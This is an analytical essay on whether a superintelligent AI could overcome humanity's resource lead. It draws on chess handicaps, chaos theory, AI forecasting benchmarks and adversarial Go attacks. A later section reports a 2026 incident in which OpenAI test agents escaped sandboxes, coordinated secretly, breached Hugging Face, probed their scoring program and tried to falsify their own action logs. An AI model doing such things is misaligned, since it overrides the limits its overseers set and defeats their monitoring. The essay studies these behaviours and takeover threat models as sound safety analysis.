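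More time may even harm the side with less material. Kolby Mcgowan, who has generated training games for the project, explains in Kaufman's discussion thread that if the search runs long enough, it finds the answer to each of Leela's own traps and stops trying them. The group limits the search partly for this reason. Before Leela played a slow match at knight odds against the grandmaster Joel Benjamin in January 2025, Naphth (2025) announced in *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* that the bot would examine 20,000 positions per move, so only Benjamin could use any extra time. In *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, Blass (2025) quotes a message that put Benjamin ahead by 4 to 3 with one game left, which meant the bot could no longer win the match.

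Time can therefore be traded for material. Any player strong enough to beat Leela at knight odds in slow games would have an even match at some faster speed, which Leela Chess Zero calls the "fair time control". Kaufman guesses that Nakamura's is ten minutes plus five seconds per move. Over a 60-move game, that is three times as much time as Nakamura had when he scored 12.5 per cent. If the guess is right, tripling his time would raise his performance by about 340 rating points.

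### What a piece is worth

These results show roughly how strong a person has to be to hold Leela to an even score at each handicap. FIDE, the international chess federation, usually rates strong players a few hundred points lower than Lichess does.

| Leela's handicap | Time per player | Rating for an even score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 90 min + 30 s per move | about 2600 FIDE | Leela Chess Zero |
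| Rook | 90 min + 30 s per move | about 2400 FIDE | Leela Chess Zero |
| Rook | 3 min + 2 s per move | about 2900 FIDE | Leela Chess Zero |
| Queen for knight | 3 min + 1 s per move | about 2860 Lichess blitz | Leela Chess Zero |
| Queen (Leela White, early 2025) | 3 min + 2 s per move | 2767 Lichess blitz | Kaufman |

The person who ran the bot in Jerusalem estimated both slow-game figures, and the estimate for knight odds is based on very few games.

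The value of a piece in rating points depends on the strength of the weaker player. Kaufman puts a knight at around 1,000 points if that player is about as strong as an International Master, perhaps 600 if they are rated 1800, and about 50 if they are an average eight-year-old. A master can keep the extra knight and exchange pieces until it decides the game, whereas an eight-year-old soon loses a knight by accident. Leela Chess Zero's estimate for the bot that starts at least two pieces down, and so suits weaker opponents, is only about 70 rating points per point of material, or 210 for a knight.

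A lead in resources is worth more to a side that knows how to use it. When titotal was a child, his father could beat him at queen odds, but Stockfish could not do so later. A commenter on titotal's post gives the example of strategy video games, where experienced human players reliably beat computer opponents that often receive large extra resources at the harder levels. If people had the help of an AI nearly as good as a hostile one, a fairly small lead in resources might be enough to defeat the hostile AI. titotal suggests that a less intelligent AI under human control might defeat a much more intelligent one for this reason.

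### What transfers from chess

Odds games show that skill cannot win from every chess position. In the discussion of the queen-for-knight challenge, Graham Laight points out that a bot playing at these odds cannot win, or even draw, unless its opponent makes a mistake. Better training can only make such mistakes more likely. Some handicaps are so large that the opponent can make ordinary mistakes and still win, as when the engine has only its king. The strongest version of the claim about superintelligence, that it would win from practically any starting position, therefore needs an argument that humanity's lead is not this large.

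But people have often underestimated how large a handicap skill can overcome. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* estimated that a pawn is worth about 200 rating points, so losing its queen would drop AlphaZero from about 3500 to about 1500, and a grandmaster rated 2500 should reliably crush it. By the end of 2025, a person needed to be close to International Master strength just to break even in blitz against Leela playing without its queen. The grandmaster would probably still win a slow game, since Kaufman, at 78, says he generally beats the queen-odds bot at rapid speeds. But the estimate of 1500 was far too low for fast games, because it assumed that a pawn is always worth the same number of rating points and ignored the effect of practice at odds.

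Similarly, an AI system that has never had to work with few resources may do badly when first tested, and that test would reveal little about how well it could do with practice. But Leela practiced by playing hundreds of thousands of complete games, each with a clear result, against good imitations of its human opponents. Probably no system could rehearse a conflict with humanity as often or as realistically.

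These results don't show which handicap corresponds to humanity's actual lead in resources, as titotal acknowledges about his own experiment. He thinks an extra queen is equivalent to having far more than 30 per cent more people, since generals have won battles while heavily outnumbered. He also thinks humanity's lead could be enormous if it caught a hostile AI early, while the AI still depended on people for its electricity and servers. Further chess games could not settle whether that situation is more like knight odds, which would suggest that the AI wins, or a bare king, which would suggest that it loses.

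## How the real world differs from a chessboard

Chess players see the whole board, know all the rules, face one opponent and play a game without chance events. A conflict over the physical world would have none of these features. Only some of the differences help the weaker side, though critics often conclude that skill would count for less in such a conflict.

### Hidden information and chance

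In poker, players cannot see each other's cards, and the next card is random. Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, still beat four leading professionals in 2017 over 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. It had worked out how often to bet, fold and bluff so that no opponent could profit much from guessing its cards. In 2019 its successor, Pluribus, beat professionals at six-player tables.

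StarCraft II is a strategy video game in which players see only the territory near their own units and all move at once. DeepMind's program AlphaStar reached the game's Grandmaster league in 2019, ahead of 99.8 per cent of ranked human players. An early version lost a live match to the professional Grzegorz Komincz, who kept raiding its base from a transport ship, drawing its army home each time. Human players rarely find a weakness they can exploit repeatedly in the chess program Stockfish.

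Hidden information alone doesn't protect the weaker side. A good poker player needs only better odds than the opponent, and can get them without knowing the opponent's cards. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) cites the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who say poker and warfare are both very uncertain but still reward skill, because the best moves reliably raise the chance of success.

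In these games, though, each side can hide about as much as the other under the rules. A superintelligence running on someone else's servers might be at a disadvantage, since the owners could log everything it writes and keep their own plans on paper. Its advantage would be that it knows its own abilities and intentions, while people have to infer them. Which matters more probably depends on how closely people are watching it.

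Chance helps the weaker side most when a single event decides the outcome. A player with a 60 per cent chance of winning each game loses a single game 40 per cent of the time, but wins a majority of 101 games about 98 per cent of the time. An agent that could spread its effort over many small gambles would benefit from the same averaging, unless its first failure exposed it and people shut it down.

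### Unknown rules, other players and moves outside the game

Nobody knows every flaw in the world's software or what every possible molecule does in the body. The side that learns such things faster has an advantage. That would often be the more intelligent side, provided it can run the necessary tests, but at the start people own the laboratories.

A real conflict would also have many parties. The board game Diplomacy has seven players who negotiate in private and then move simultaneously, and players need allies to do well. In 2022, Meta's program Cicero played 40 games in an online league, negotiating in written English. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top tenth of participants who played more than one game. A skilled negotiator may therefore be able to recruit additional players as allies. But Cicero's opponents did not know that one player was a program,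 and they had no reason to unite against it. If people recognised a hostile AI as a common enemy, each additional party could be another opponent, so having many parties favours the AI only while it stays hidden or keeps people divided.

Real opponents can also make moves that no rulebook lists. In a LessWrong discussion of *You can't predict a game of pinball*, a commenter names nine ways to get a high pinball score without playing well, including hiring a professional, steering the ball with magnets and opening the back of the machine with a credit card. A more intelligent agent would presumably think of more such tricks. But people can use them too. Someone losing to a chess engine can unplug it, and people would initially control the power to most machines.

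The difference that most clearly favours the weaker side is the lack of rehearsal. Each of AlphaStar's early agents played the equivalent of up to 200 years of StarCraft in training. A game-playing program can try a move, see what happens, and return to the same position to try another, as Barak and Edelman point out in their 2022 essay *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, but nobody can do this in the real world.

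Learning from trial and error gets much harder as plans get longer. Suppose a learner gets a reward only at the end of a plan, and each step has a 10 per cent chance of leading to a dead end. It will complete a 50-step plan about once in 200 attempts, and a 100-step plan about once in 38,000. It therefore gets almost no information about which early steps were good.

People develop expertise in much the same way. Weather forecasters become good at their job because they face the same task every day and soon learn whether they were right. Intelligence analysts often face unique cases and may never find out whether they were right. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* cites research that lists them among the professions that perform poorly. An AI could still practise the parts of a conflict that give quick feedback, such as breaking into computers. Its developers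 could practise too, by running copies of it through as many staged situations as they liked, although the AI might behave differently if it recognised the staging.

### Chaos and the prediction horizon

Uncertainty can also come from the way physical systems behave. In a chaotic system, small errors in measuring the present state grow exponentially. Suppose the initial error is δ and it grows at a rate λ, so that it reaches δe^(λt) after time t. A forecast is useful until the error reaches Δ, the largest error the forecaster can tolerate. Solving δe^(λT) = Δ gives the prediction horizon, which is how far ahead the forecast remains useful:

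T ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

Because the forecast horizon depends on the logarithm of the measurement error, reducing that error by a given factor always adds the same amount of time. If errors double every two days, their growth rate λ is (ln 2)/2, or about 0.35 per day. Measurements a thousand times better then add ln(1,000)/λ, or about 20 days. To gain another 20 days, the forecaster would need measurements a million times better than the original ones.

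*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) analyzes a ball bouncing without friction among three round discs, each with a radius of 2 cm and at least 5 cm from the others. If two balls approach a disc on parallel paths a tiny distance apart, they strike its curved edge at slightly different angles and leave in slightly different directions. By the time they reach the next disc, the gap between them has grown at least fivefold.

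After 12 bounces, the gap between the two balls has grown by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million. An initial error the width of an atom has become 2.4 cm, enough for one ball to hit a disc that the other misses. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from predicting much further, because fixing the ball's position more precisely makes its velocity less certain. A camera accurate to a tenth of a millimetre allows a forecast of about three bounces, and making it a million times more accurate adds only about nine.

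In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, published by AI Impacts, Heninger and Aysja Johnson conclude that some tasks have a low performance ceiling that no amount of intelligence can raise. For example, when forecasting the weather more than about ten days ahead, detailed simulations do worse than a guess based on past weather at the same place. A superintelligence might still be better than people at predicting the statistics of a chaotic system, such as how often storms occur, but in some systems even the statistics change unpredictably.

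How much this matters depends on how fast errors grow, which varies between systems. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) compares Lyapunov times, the time an error takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7. The Lyapunov time is typically less than a second for chaotic activity in neurons and probably at least 100,000 years for the slow movement of rock in the earth's mantle.

Chaos thus rules out some of the more extravagant stories about superintelligence. In one that AI Impacts describes, an AI locked in a box says something that slightly changes its listener's tone of voice in the next conversation, which starts a chain of events that ends with factories building deadly nanomachines. No agent could calculate such a chain in advance. If the relevant brain activity is chaotic, an AI also couldn't simulate a particular person exactly and test thousands of sentences on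 the copy to find one that works. But persuasion doesn't need that much precision. A commenter on the AI Impacts essay replied that people already manipulate each other very successfully without simulating anyone's neurons.

### Barak and Edelman on long-range strategy

Barak and Edelman argue that superhuman intelligence would give little advantage in long-range strategy because the distant future is so hard to predict. They grant for the sake of argument that an AI might far outperform all humans in many fields. But the further ahead anyone plans, the more the outcome depends on chance and on many other people, who are hard to predict. Beyond some point, extra intelligence adds almost nothing, because even the best forecaster does no better than someone using a simple rule of thumb.

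Intelligence would therefore be most valuable for medium-range goals, where prediction is difficult but possible. Barak and Edelman expect an AI engineer to be far better than a human engineer without AI tools, since anyone can test a bridge design before building it. They expect an AI chief executive to have a much smaller advantage over a human one, if any. Taking over the world is a long-range goal in their sense, because it could involve founding companies, winning political campaigns in several countries and building secret laboratories. They conclude that an AI pursuing it would not have an insurmountable advantage over people who use AI tools for shorter tasks.

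AI Impacts accepts that chaos sets limits, and that these may make the gap in skill smaller than one would expect, but thinks they are unlikely to bring it close to zero. Intelligence still helps in unpredictable situations because good rules of thumb are hard to work out, although each further gain helps less. Many things that people do badly are also not inherently unpredictable.

Barak and Edelman claim only that an AI is unlikely to find a long-range plan that gives it a significant advantage. A reader of their essay objected that the AI would need just one such plan, so they would have to show that every one fails, but a claim about likelihood doesn't require that. Their argument does depend on the plan being long, though. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the decisive attack could be over within a second, so a ten-day limit on forecasting would not prevent it. The argument is stronger against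 the preparations, which might take months or years.

### Acting well without long forecasts

Heninger's pinball essay claims that nobody can plan a consistently good strategy without being able to predict what will happen. Skilled pinball players are a counterexample. Heninger himself describes how they catch the ball on the flippers and aim it at ramps that return it to them, avoiding the parts of the table where its motion is chaotic. According to a review in the *You can’t predict a game of pinball* discussion, professionals can play for days without losing a ball, until they are too tired to continue.

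The players do this by correcting errors before they grow. If errors double every two days, an error left alone for 40 days becomes about a million times larger. Someone who measures and corrects it every day faces growth of only about 41 per cent each time and never needs to forecast more than a day ahead. The commenter who listed the pinball tricks gives the example of fusion reactors, whose chaotic plasma would escape within milliseconds if fast control systems did not hold it in place. Those systems work because they are fast, even though they are not very intelligent. The commenter argues that speed, good prediction and powerful intervention can partly substitute for one another.

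Constant correction greatly reduces the need for foresight, but it requires the agent to keep observing the system and acting on it. AI Impacts notes that anyone trying to control the weather would have to adjust their interventions daily. A commenter on the omniscience essay adds that a controller loses its hold on a chaotic system once it loses contact with it. The same commenter argues that defenders with much less intelligence than an intruder could cancel its influence if they can observe and respond faster, and that they could make themselves harder to predict by basing decisions on random numbers. For an AI hiding on rented servers, each correction might also be another chance for someone to notice it.

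Another approach is to choose plans that don't depend on unpredictable details. An insurer doesn't know which houses will burn down, but it can still set profitable prices. Similarly, an AI that obtained money and more computers would be better placed in almost any future, whoever won the next election. Plans like these are much more likely to work than plans that rely on a long chain of calculated consequences, because fewer predictions have to be right.

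An agent can also make events more predictable. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* gives the example of a double pendulum, which can swing chaotically but stays upright if someone vibrates it quickly enough. The pinball commenter suggests that a government that can't forecast or steer hurricanes could change its tax and insurance rules decades in advance, so that fewer people live on the coast when one arrives. Changing those rules takes a great deal of power over other people's choices, which a superintelligence would not have at the start.

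*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* also argues that chaos doesn't make intelligence useless, since it limits human planning too and people still build cities and win wars. A commenter on pinball likewise argues that an AI only has to outperform humans, so it doesn't need to overcome the limits physics sets. The paper argues that to show a superintelligence would have little advantage, a critic would have to show that humanity has already found nearly all the useful regularities in the world, which is hard to believe while science is still advancing.

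In Google DeepMind's report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) take a similar view. They list limits on any superintelligence, including the finite precision of measurements and the time that physical processes take. They caution that it is hard to tell from such limits whether a particular achievement, such as curing ageing, is possible. It is also hard to tell from them whether a superintelligence could defeat humanity. The horizon formula can rule out a plan that needs a weather forecast for a particular day next year, but most plans do not need such a forecast.

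### How well AI systems forecast world events

The best evidence on how much skill helps people predict politics and economics comes from forecasting tournaments, whose top performers are known as superforecasters. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues in which superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could tell events that would happen from those that would not as reliably as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead.

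A fivefold increase is more than the horizon formula would predict if chaos had limited the ordinary forecasters, because better measurements only add to the horizon. Poor reasoning and missing information probably held them back, and more intelligence could help correct both. But the advantage may not extend much further into the future. An earlier study by Philip Tetlock found that experts' long-term political forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein concluded that such forecasting was impossible, and asked who could know how the twentieth century would have gone if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female.

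AI systems were still clearly worse than the best human forecasters in 2025. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that bots trailed professional forecasters in each of four consecutive quarters, by about 11 points in the third quarter of 2024 and about 20 in the second quarter of 2025. In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) said people were still ahead and projected that AI would overtake its professionals by mid-2027.

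The gap seems to have closed faster than that. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. ForecastBench is a continuously updated test in which, as Epoch AI explains, forecasters give probabilities for events whose outcomes nobody knows yet. Its questions come from prediction markets and from databases on subjects such as armed conflict and the economy. One of the systems at parity, Cassi, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. In September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants, and other AIs came second and fifth.

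Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer, disputes the claim of parity. Its *Not So Fast* objects that ForecastBench compares improving AI systems with human forecasts collected once, in 2024. Its earlier post, *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, points out that the questions with known answers so far are mostly those with the shortest time horizons. ForecastBench therefore provides the least evidence about long horizons, which are the subject of Barak and Edelman's argument.

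*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) points out that ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price on questions from prediction markets, so a system can score well by copying that price. By 11 August 2026, 442 of the 527 forecasters tested had done worse than the price they were given, and none, including the superforecasters, had reliably beaten it. The Metaculus Cup is also weaker evidence than it sounds. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies that competed, compares tournaments of this kind to exhibition matches.

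Even with these doubts, it is no longer plausible that AI systems are simply bad at judging world events. Their main advantage for now is how much work they can do. The same forecaster says an AI can do a week of his research in half an hour, and describes one reading election results in Amharic for a question about Ethiopia. Developers can also test a bot on a past event by giving it only the information available beforehand, then wipe its memory and try again with different instructions. This partly makes up for being unable to reset the world.

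The fact that AI forecasters roughly match the best people doesn't show how much better forecasting can get. Chess programs also reached human level, then became far stronger. If AI forecasters still did no better than superforecasters after several more years of improvement, that would be good evidence that forecasting can't get much better, but a few months of results are not enough to show this.

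The tests also mostly measure how well a system predicts what will happen, while a planner has to know what would happen if it acted in a certain way. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that, about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had tried such conditional questions on AI systems, which did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Experts there thought the systems were still behind the best superforecasters at this. A planner in a conflict would face a harder version of the task, since its opponents would hide their intentions and change their plans in response to its moves.

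## Why the weaker side may not see the plan coming

A weaker side may be able to stop a plan it couldn't have invented, as long as it recognises the plan in time. The prediction that a superintelligence would win therefore depends partly on people failing to recognise what it is doing, which could happen for several reasons.

### Four ways to miss a plan

People may see a move and misjudge its value. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo surprised the champion Lee Sedol with the 37th move of a game between them (known as "move 37"). The move was visible on the board, but *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a complete surprise to both Lee and the commentators.

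People may also never consider one of the other side's options. In 2026, OpenAI ran security tests in which it expected each AI agent to work alone. The agents instead used a shared service for installing software as a message board, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

A plan may rest on a fact that its opponents don't know. Arbital gives the example of showing someone in the 11th century a sketch of an air conditioner. They would not see that the machine cools a house, because they don't know the physics that makes it work.

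Finally, people may misread the opponent's goal. Ajeya Cotra, an outside investigator of the OpenAI incident, at first assumed that the agents had attacked another company to steal the answers to their tests. Most of them were actually trying to find out how the tests were scored (Cotra, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, 2026).

Defenders can miss a plan for different reasons, and each needs a different remedy. Longer analysis can reveal the value of a move they can already see, but it can't supply a physical fact that nobody has measured. Even defenders who know every possible move may guard the wrong thing if they misjudge the opponent's goal.

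### Rich domains and strong uncontainability

Arbital calls a setting a rich domain if it has too many options to search and no known rule that excludes surprises. Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) is not a rich domain, because a game lasts at most nine moves, which can come in no more than 362,880 orders, and symmetry makes most of these equivalent. Even a perfect player can only draw against someone who knows the right replies.

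Chess has far too many positions to search, but its rules still make many things impossible. For example, a bishop that starts on a white square never reaches a black one. The rules also let an amateur check a winning line she could never have found, if someone plays it out for her, including the replies she would have tried.

A chess game between two people in a room is much richer than the game on the board. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists other ways to win, such as bribing the opponent with candy, drugging them, switching pieces when they look away, or sabotaging the cameras so that the opponent seems to have cheated. Even noughts and crosses becomes rich if a player can pay a bystander to punch the opponent. The article concludes that almost every real-world problem is rich, or might be for all we know, because most things in the world affect many others.

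But an effect is only useful if the agent can control it. Arbital's example is a pebble thrown on Earth, which exerts a tiny gravitational pull on the moon. No agent could use that pull to achieve anything there. So people trying to show that a system is safe can sometimes argue that a connection is too weak to exploit, without proving that no connection exists.

An agent is strongly uncontainable when its winning plans rest on facts its opponent doesn't know, so the opponent wouldn't recognise them as winning plans even if shown them. For example, an 11th-century reader could understand a plan to cool a house by running river water over its surfaces. An air conditioner squeezes a vapour until it is hot enough to give off heat outdoors, then lets it expand and take in heat indoors. Someone who doesn't know how pressure affects temperature would have no reason to expect cold air from this,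 however carefully they studied a sketch of the machine.

This example compares two centuries. People today are probably not much more intelligent by nature than people were then, but they have the results of about 900 years of experiments by a great many people. The example shows that a lead in knowledge can make a plan unrecognisable, but not that a more intelligent agent could quickly build up such a lead, particularly if its opponents own the laboratories.

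People don't have to understand a machine to stop it. A suspicious villager could have smashed the air conditioner with a hammer. A plan that nobody can evaluate is safe from interference only if people don't notice it or if they tolerate things they can't explain. Companies that use AI systems tolerate a good deal they can't explain, because they can't check all the work the systems produce.

### How game theory models a missing option

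In ordinary game theory, every player knows which actions are available, though she may be unsure which ones her opponent will choose. The game theorists Aviad Heifetz, Martin Meier and Burkhard Schipper developed models in which players can be unaware of some actions. Their models contain several versions of the same game, some of which leave out certain actions. Each player reasons within the version that contains only the actions she is aware of. A player who is aware of more actions can also work out how the game looks to an opponent who is aware of fewer.

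Suppose an attacker can enter a fort through the gate, over the wall, or through a tunnel that the defender has never heard of. The defender has one guard, who stops any attack at the entrance he is guarding. She thinks there are only two entrances, so she tosses a coin to decide where to post him and expects to stop half of all attacks. The attacker knows about the tunnel and knows that she doesn't, so he uses it and gets in every time.

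The defender made no error of reasoning, since a much better strategist with the same list of entrances would also have tossed the coin. Being unaware of the tunnel is different from giving it a probability of zero. A defender who thinks the tunnel has collapsed can ask herself how sure she is and send someone to look, but one who has never thought of a tunnel has no belief to check.

After soldiers come up through the floor, the defender knows that this attack is possible and will guard against it next time. A surprise of this kind is therefore most dangerous when she won't get another chance to defend. Even before the attack, she might suspect that there are attacks she hasn't thought of. She could then keep the guard in the courtyard, where he could respond to an attack from anywhere but would take longer to reach the gate or the wall.

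### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

The best direct evidence on whether people can learn to see what a stronger player sees comes from chess. Because AlphaZero learned without human games, its play may rely on ideas that people never developed. Schut and colleagues searched its neural network for patterns of internal activity that went with particular kinds of plan. They kept a pattern only if it contained something absent from human games and they could teach it to another AI program. They then used positions that illustrated each pattern as puzzles, with AlphaZero's move as the correct answer.

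Four grandmasters took part, three rated between 2700 and 2800 and one between 2600 and 2700. Each first tried to solve a set of puzzles without help, then studied AlphaZero's calculations for the same positions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. Their scores rose from 0 to 42 per cent, from 33 to 58, from 25 to 42, and from 38 to 44.

In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop, provokes a pawn move, and then retreats the bishop to a modest square. The grandmaster moved the bishop straight to that square. Several moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and come out ahead, but only if the pawn has moved. After seeing the calculations, the grandmaster called AlphaZero's move clever.

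The sample is small. The percentages are consistent with 12 puzzles per stage for three of the players and 16 for the fourth. If so, the group solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 52 afterwards, and the fourth player improved by one puzzle. No comparison group tried the second set without seeing AlphaZero's calculations, so part of the gain could come from easier puzzles. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the difficulty may have varied.

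Even after the lesson, the grandmasters missed more than half of AlphaZero's moves. In their written comments, they often mentioned the right move but chose another, perhaps because they trusted more familiar strategies. Yet they had unusually good conditions for learning, because the researchers could look inside AlphaZero, show its calculations and choose ideas that had already proved teachable. A hostile agent would try to keep its calculations secret, although developers with access to its internal workings might still learn something.

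### Blind spots on the stronger side

The stronger player can also fail to see a plan coming. KataGo is a Go program that plays far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes another program trained only to beat KataGo. Go programs usually learn by playing against themselves, but this attacker played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. The attacker could also use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

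Wang and colleagues' first attacker tricked KataGo into ending the game too early. The attacker won 99.9 per cent of games against a version of KataGo that didn't search ahead, after training with about 0.13 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then changed KataGo so that this trick no longer worked, and trained a second attacker.

The second attacker lets KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, and then surrounds the ring. In Go, a player captures stones by surrounding them completely. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late to save the ring, and it loses the game as a result. The attacker won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and still won 72 per cent when KataGo examined ten million positions per move.

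Both attackers lose to human amateurs. An Elo rating based on games against people would put them far below KataGo and give them almost no chance of beating it. Elo ratings predict results between players who are trying to play well in general, and they can fail completely when one side has trained to exploit a particular opponent. Human experts also learned the ring attack and used it to beat several superhuman programs consistently, without help from a computer.

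KataGo's weakness is far more serious than Stockfish's trouble with fortresses, because the attacker can bring it about in nearly every game.

It has also been hard to repair. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences against newly trained attackers:

- KataGo's developer added positions from the ring attack to its training. The new networks defended well against the original attacker, but a retrained one beat the version of December 2023 in 65 per cent of games. Another won 56 per cent against the version of May 2024, although KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. A third attacker found a quite different trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and won 91 per cent of games at a lower search setting.
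- Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The final version beat all the earlier attackers in the series. But a fresh attacker, trained with less than 5 per cent of the computing power spent on the defended program, won 81 per cent of games against it at 512 positions per move.
- They built a Go program on a different type of neural network. Ring attacks beat that as well.

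A person can explain to a novice how to avoid the ring attack, but KataGo lost to new variations that look almost the same to a human player. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training is the cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never find a mistake they all share. Letting KataGo search more did make the attacks harder to carry out.

The Go results are good evidence that a system with superhuman average performance can have a weakness that a far weaker opponent can exploit, but they don't show that the weaker side would find one in time. The attackers had a fixed copy of KataGo that they could play against as often as they liked. KataGo also doesn't learn from a defeat, whereas a superintelligence probably would. The developers of an AI system do have copies of it, at least at the beginning, and could search them for weaknesses before any conflict. But they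 would have to find a weakness that mattered outside a game, in a system that might behave differently when tested.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI failed to foresee what its own agents would do. The company was testing how well several models could exploit software weaknesses, and had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents got past the barriers meant to separate them from one another and from the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a company whose site hosts AI models and datasets.

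Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and that about 700 took part in the attack. Many had tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and they started looking for ways to cheat.

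OpenAI had seen some of this behaviour weeks earlier. In late May one of its teams noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to a test where agents were using an improvised message board. According to OpenAI's technical report, the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity brought down the shared service. OpenAI rebuilt it, but the leaders of that response did not know that the message board existed or understand what it meant. Tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents had a new board a day later.

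Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the incident as a failure to notice and act on several warnings. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in. OpenAI later found that monitoring tools it already used elsewhere, which read an agent's written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. So OpenAI could have detected the attack early without predicting the agents' method.

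The agents relied on software flaws that their developers had not known about. But once engineers had found these flaws, they could understand them, reproduce them and test repairs. This was not strong uncontainability, since OpenAI's staff would probably have recognised the plan if somebody had shown it to them.

The plan is hard to anticipate partly because weaknesses can be combined in so many ways. OpenAI warns in a technical report that agents can combine flaws, passwords and permissions into attacks that may not be apparent when people assess each weakness separately. If a network has 20 minor weaknesses, there are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 ways to use three of them one after another. Most of these sequences won't work, but a reviewer who looks at the weaknesses one at a time will miss the ones that do.

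People also misread the agents' aims. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been searching Hugging Face for answers to their test, and Cotra believed much the same before she investigated. But METR found that the agents already had a general way to work out the answers. The agents expected the scoring program to also check how they had obtained them, and the attack seemed mainly an attempt to learn how that program worked. OpenAI still describes the search for solutions online as a primary driver of the incident, so its account differs somewhat in emphasis from METR's.

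The agents were also wrong about their opponent. OpenAI's version of the scoring program did not check how they had found the answers, so the effort did not improve their scores. They could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

The investigators found some of this hard to see even with the records. Cotra lists five things she had badly misjudged beforehand, including the number of agents, how much they communicated, and how willing they were to fail their own tasks to help the group. She and her colleagues discovered only on their second-to-last day that agents had been trying to falsify the records of their own actions. METR also cautions that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to often unreliable AI tools, and that they lacked data on some of what the agents did.

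### Can anyone test the prediction?

Someone who says that a superintelligence will win by a method nobody can imagine seems to have an answer to every objection. If a critic explains how to prevent engineered disease and secure the power grid, the answer is that the system will do something else.

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes a related objection to Yudkowsky and Soares's theory of what AI systems will want. Yudkowsky and Soares regard the friendly behaviour of current systems as weak evidence about their real goals, because many different goals could produce it. The paper replies that, by the same reasoning, a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone. It argues that a theory is functionally unfalsifiable if it makes predictions about future superintelligence but none that anyone can check on earlier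 systems. The paper doesn't apply this objection to the idea of an unimaginable plan, but a critic easily could.

A person can predict a result without knowing how it will come about. For example, someone can predict that Stockfish will beat an amateur without knowing which moves it will play, and can test the prediction by arranging a few games. Similarly, the claim that more capable agents defeat better-equipped defenders would be wrong if, for instance, the defenders won repeatedly.

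Researchers could test that claim with systems well short of superintelligence. They could give systems of different ability the same task against the same defences, and have the defenders write down in advance every method they expect. If the more capable systems didn't win more often, or if nearly all their successes used methods on the list, the claim would lose support. Barnett and colleagues expect AI systems to pass through a wide range of abilities between being powerless and being able to take over the world. If they are right, there will be time for many such tests.

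The Hugging Face incident was an accidental test of this kind, with mixed results. The agents' methods surprised their developers, which fits the claim. But the agents were also looking for a general way to fool the scoring program, and METR saw no sign that they had found one before OpenAI shut them down. The incident is fairly weak evidence about what they could have done to OpenAI if they had been trying to defeat it, because they made little effort to hide from people.

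A list of blocked methods doesn't prove that the weaker side is safe, because the opponent may use a method the weaker side can't imagine. But almost any opponent will do something unimagined, including one that is about to lose, so this doesn't help us estimate how likely the opponent is to win. To estimate the probability that an unlisted method would succeed, we need other evidence, especially records of who won when systems of different ability met real defences.

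The claim also becomes empty if its supporters explain every defeat of an AI system by saying it wasn't intelligent enough. To avoid this, they would have to state beforehand how large an advantage should be enough, and from what starting position. Yudkowsky and Soares say a large enough advantage would win from practically anywhere, which leaves "large enough" undefined.

Tests on weaker systems can't fully settle what would happen in a conflict with a superintelligence. Two people could agree about every system built so far and still disagree about who would win that conflict, and the one who expects humanity to win would have no more direct evidence than the other. This should make both less confident, and it counts most against anyone who puts the chance of either outcome above 90 per cent.

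## What human history shows about intelligence and power

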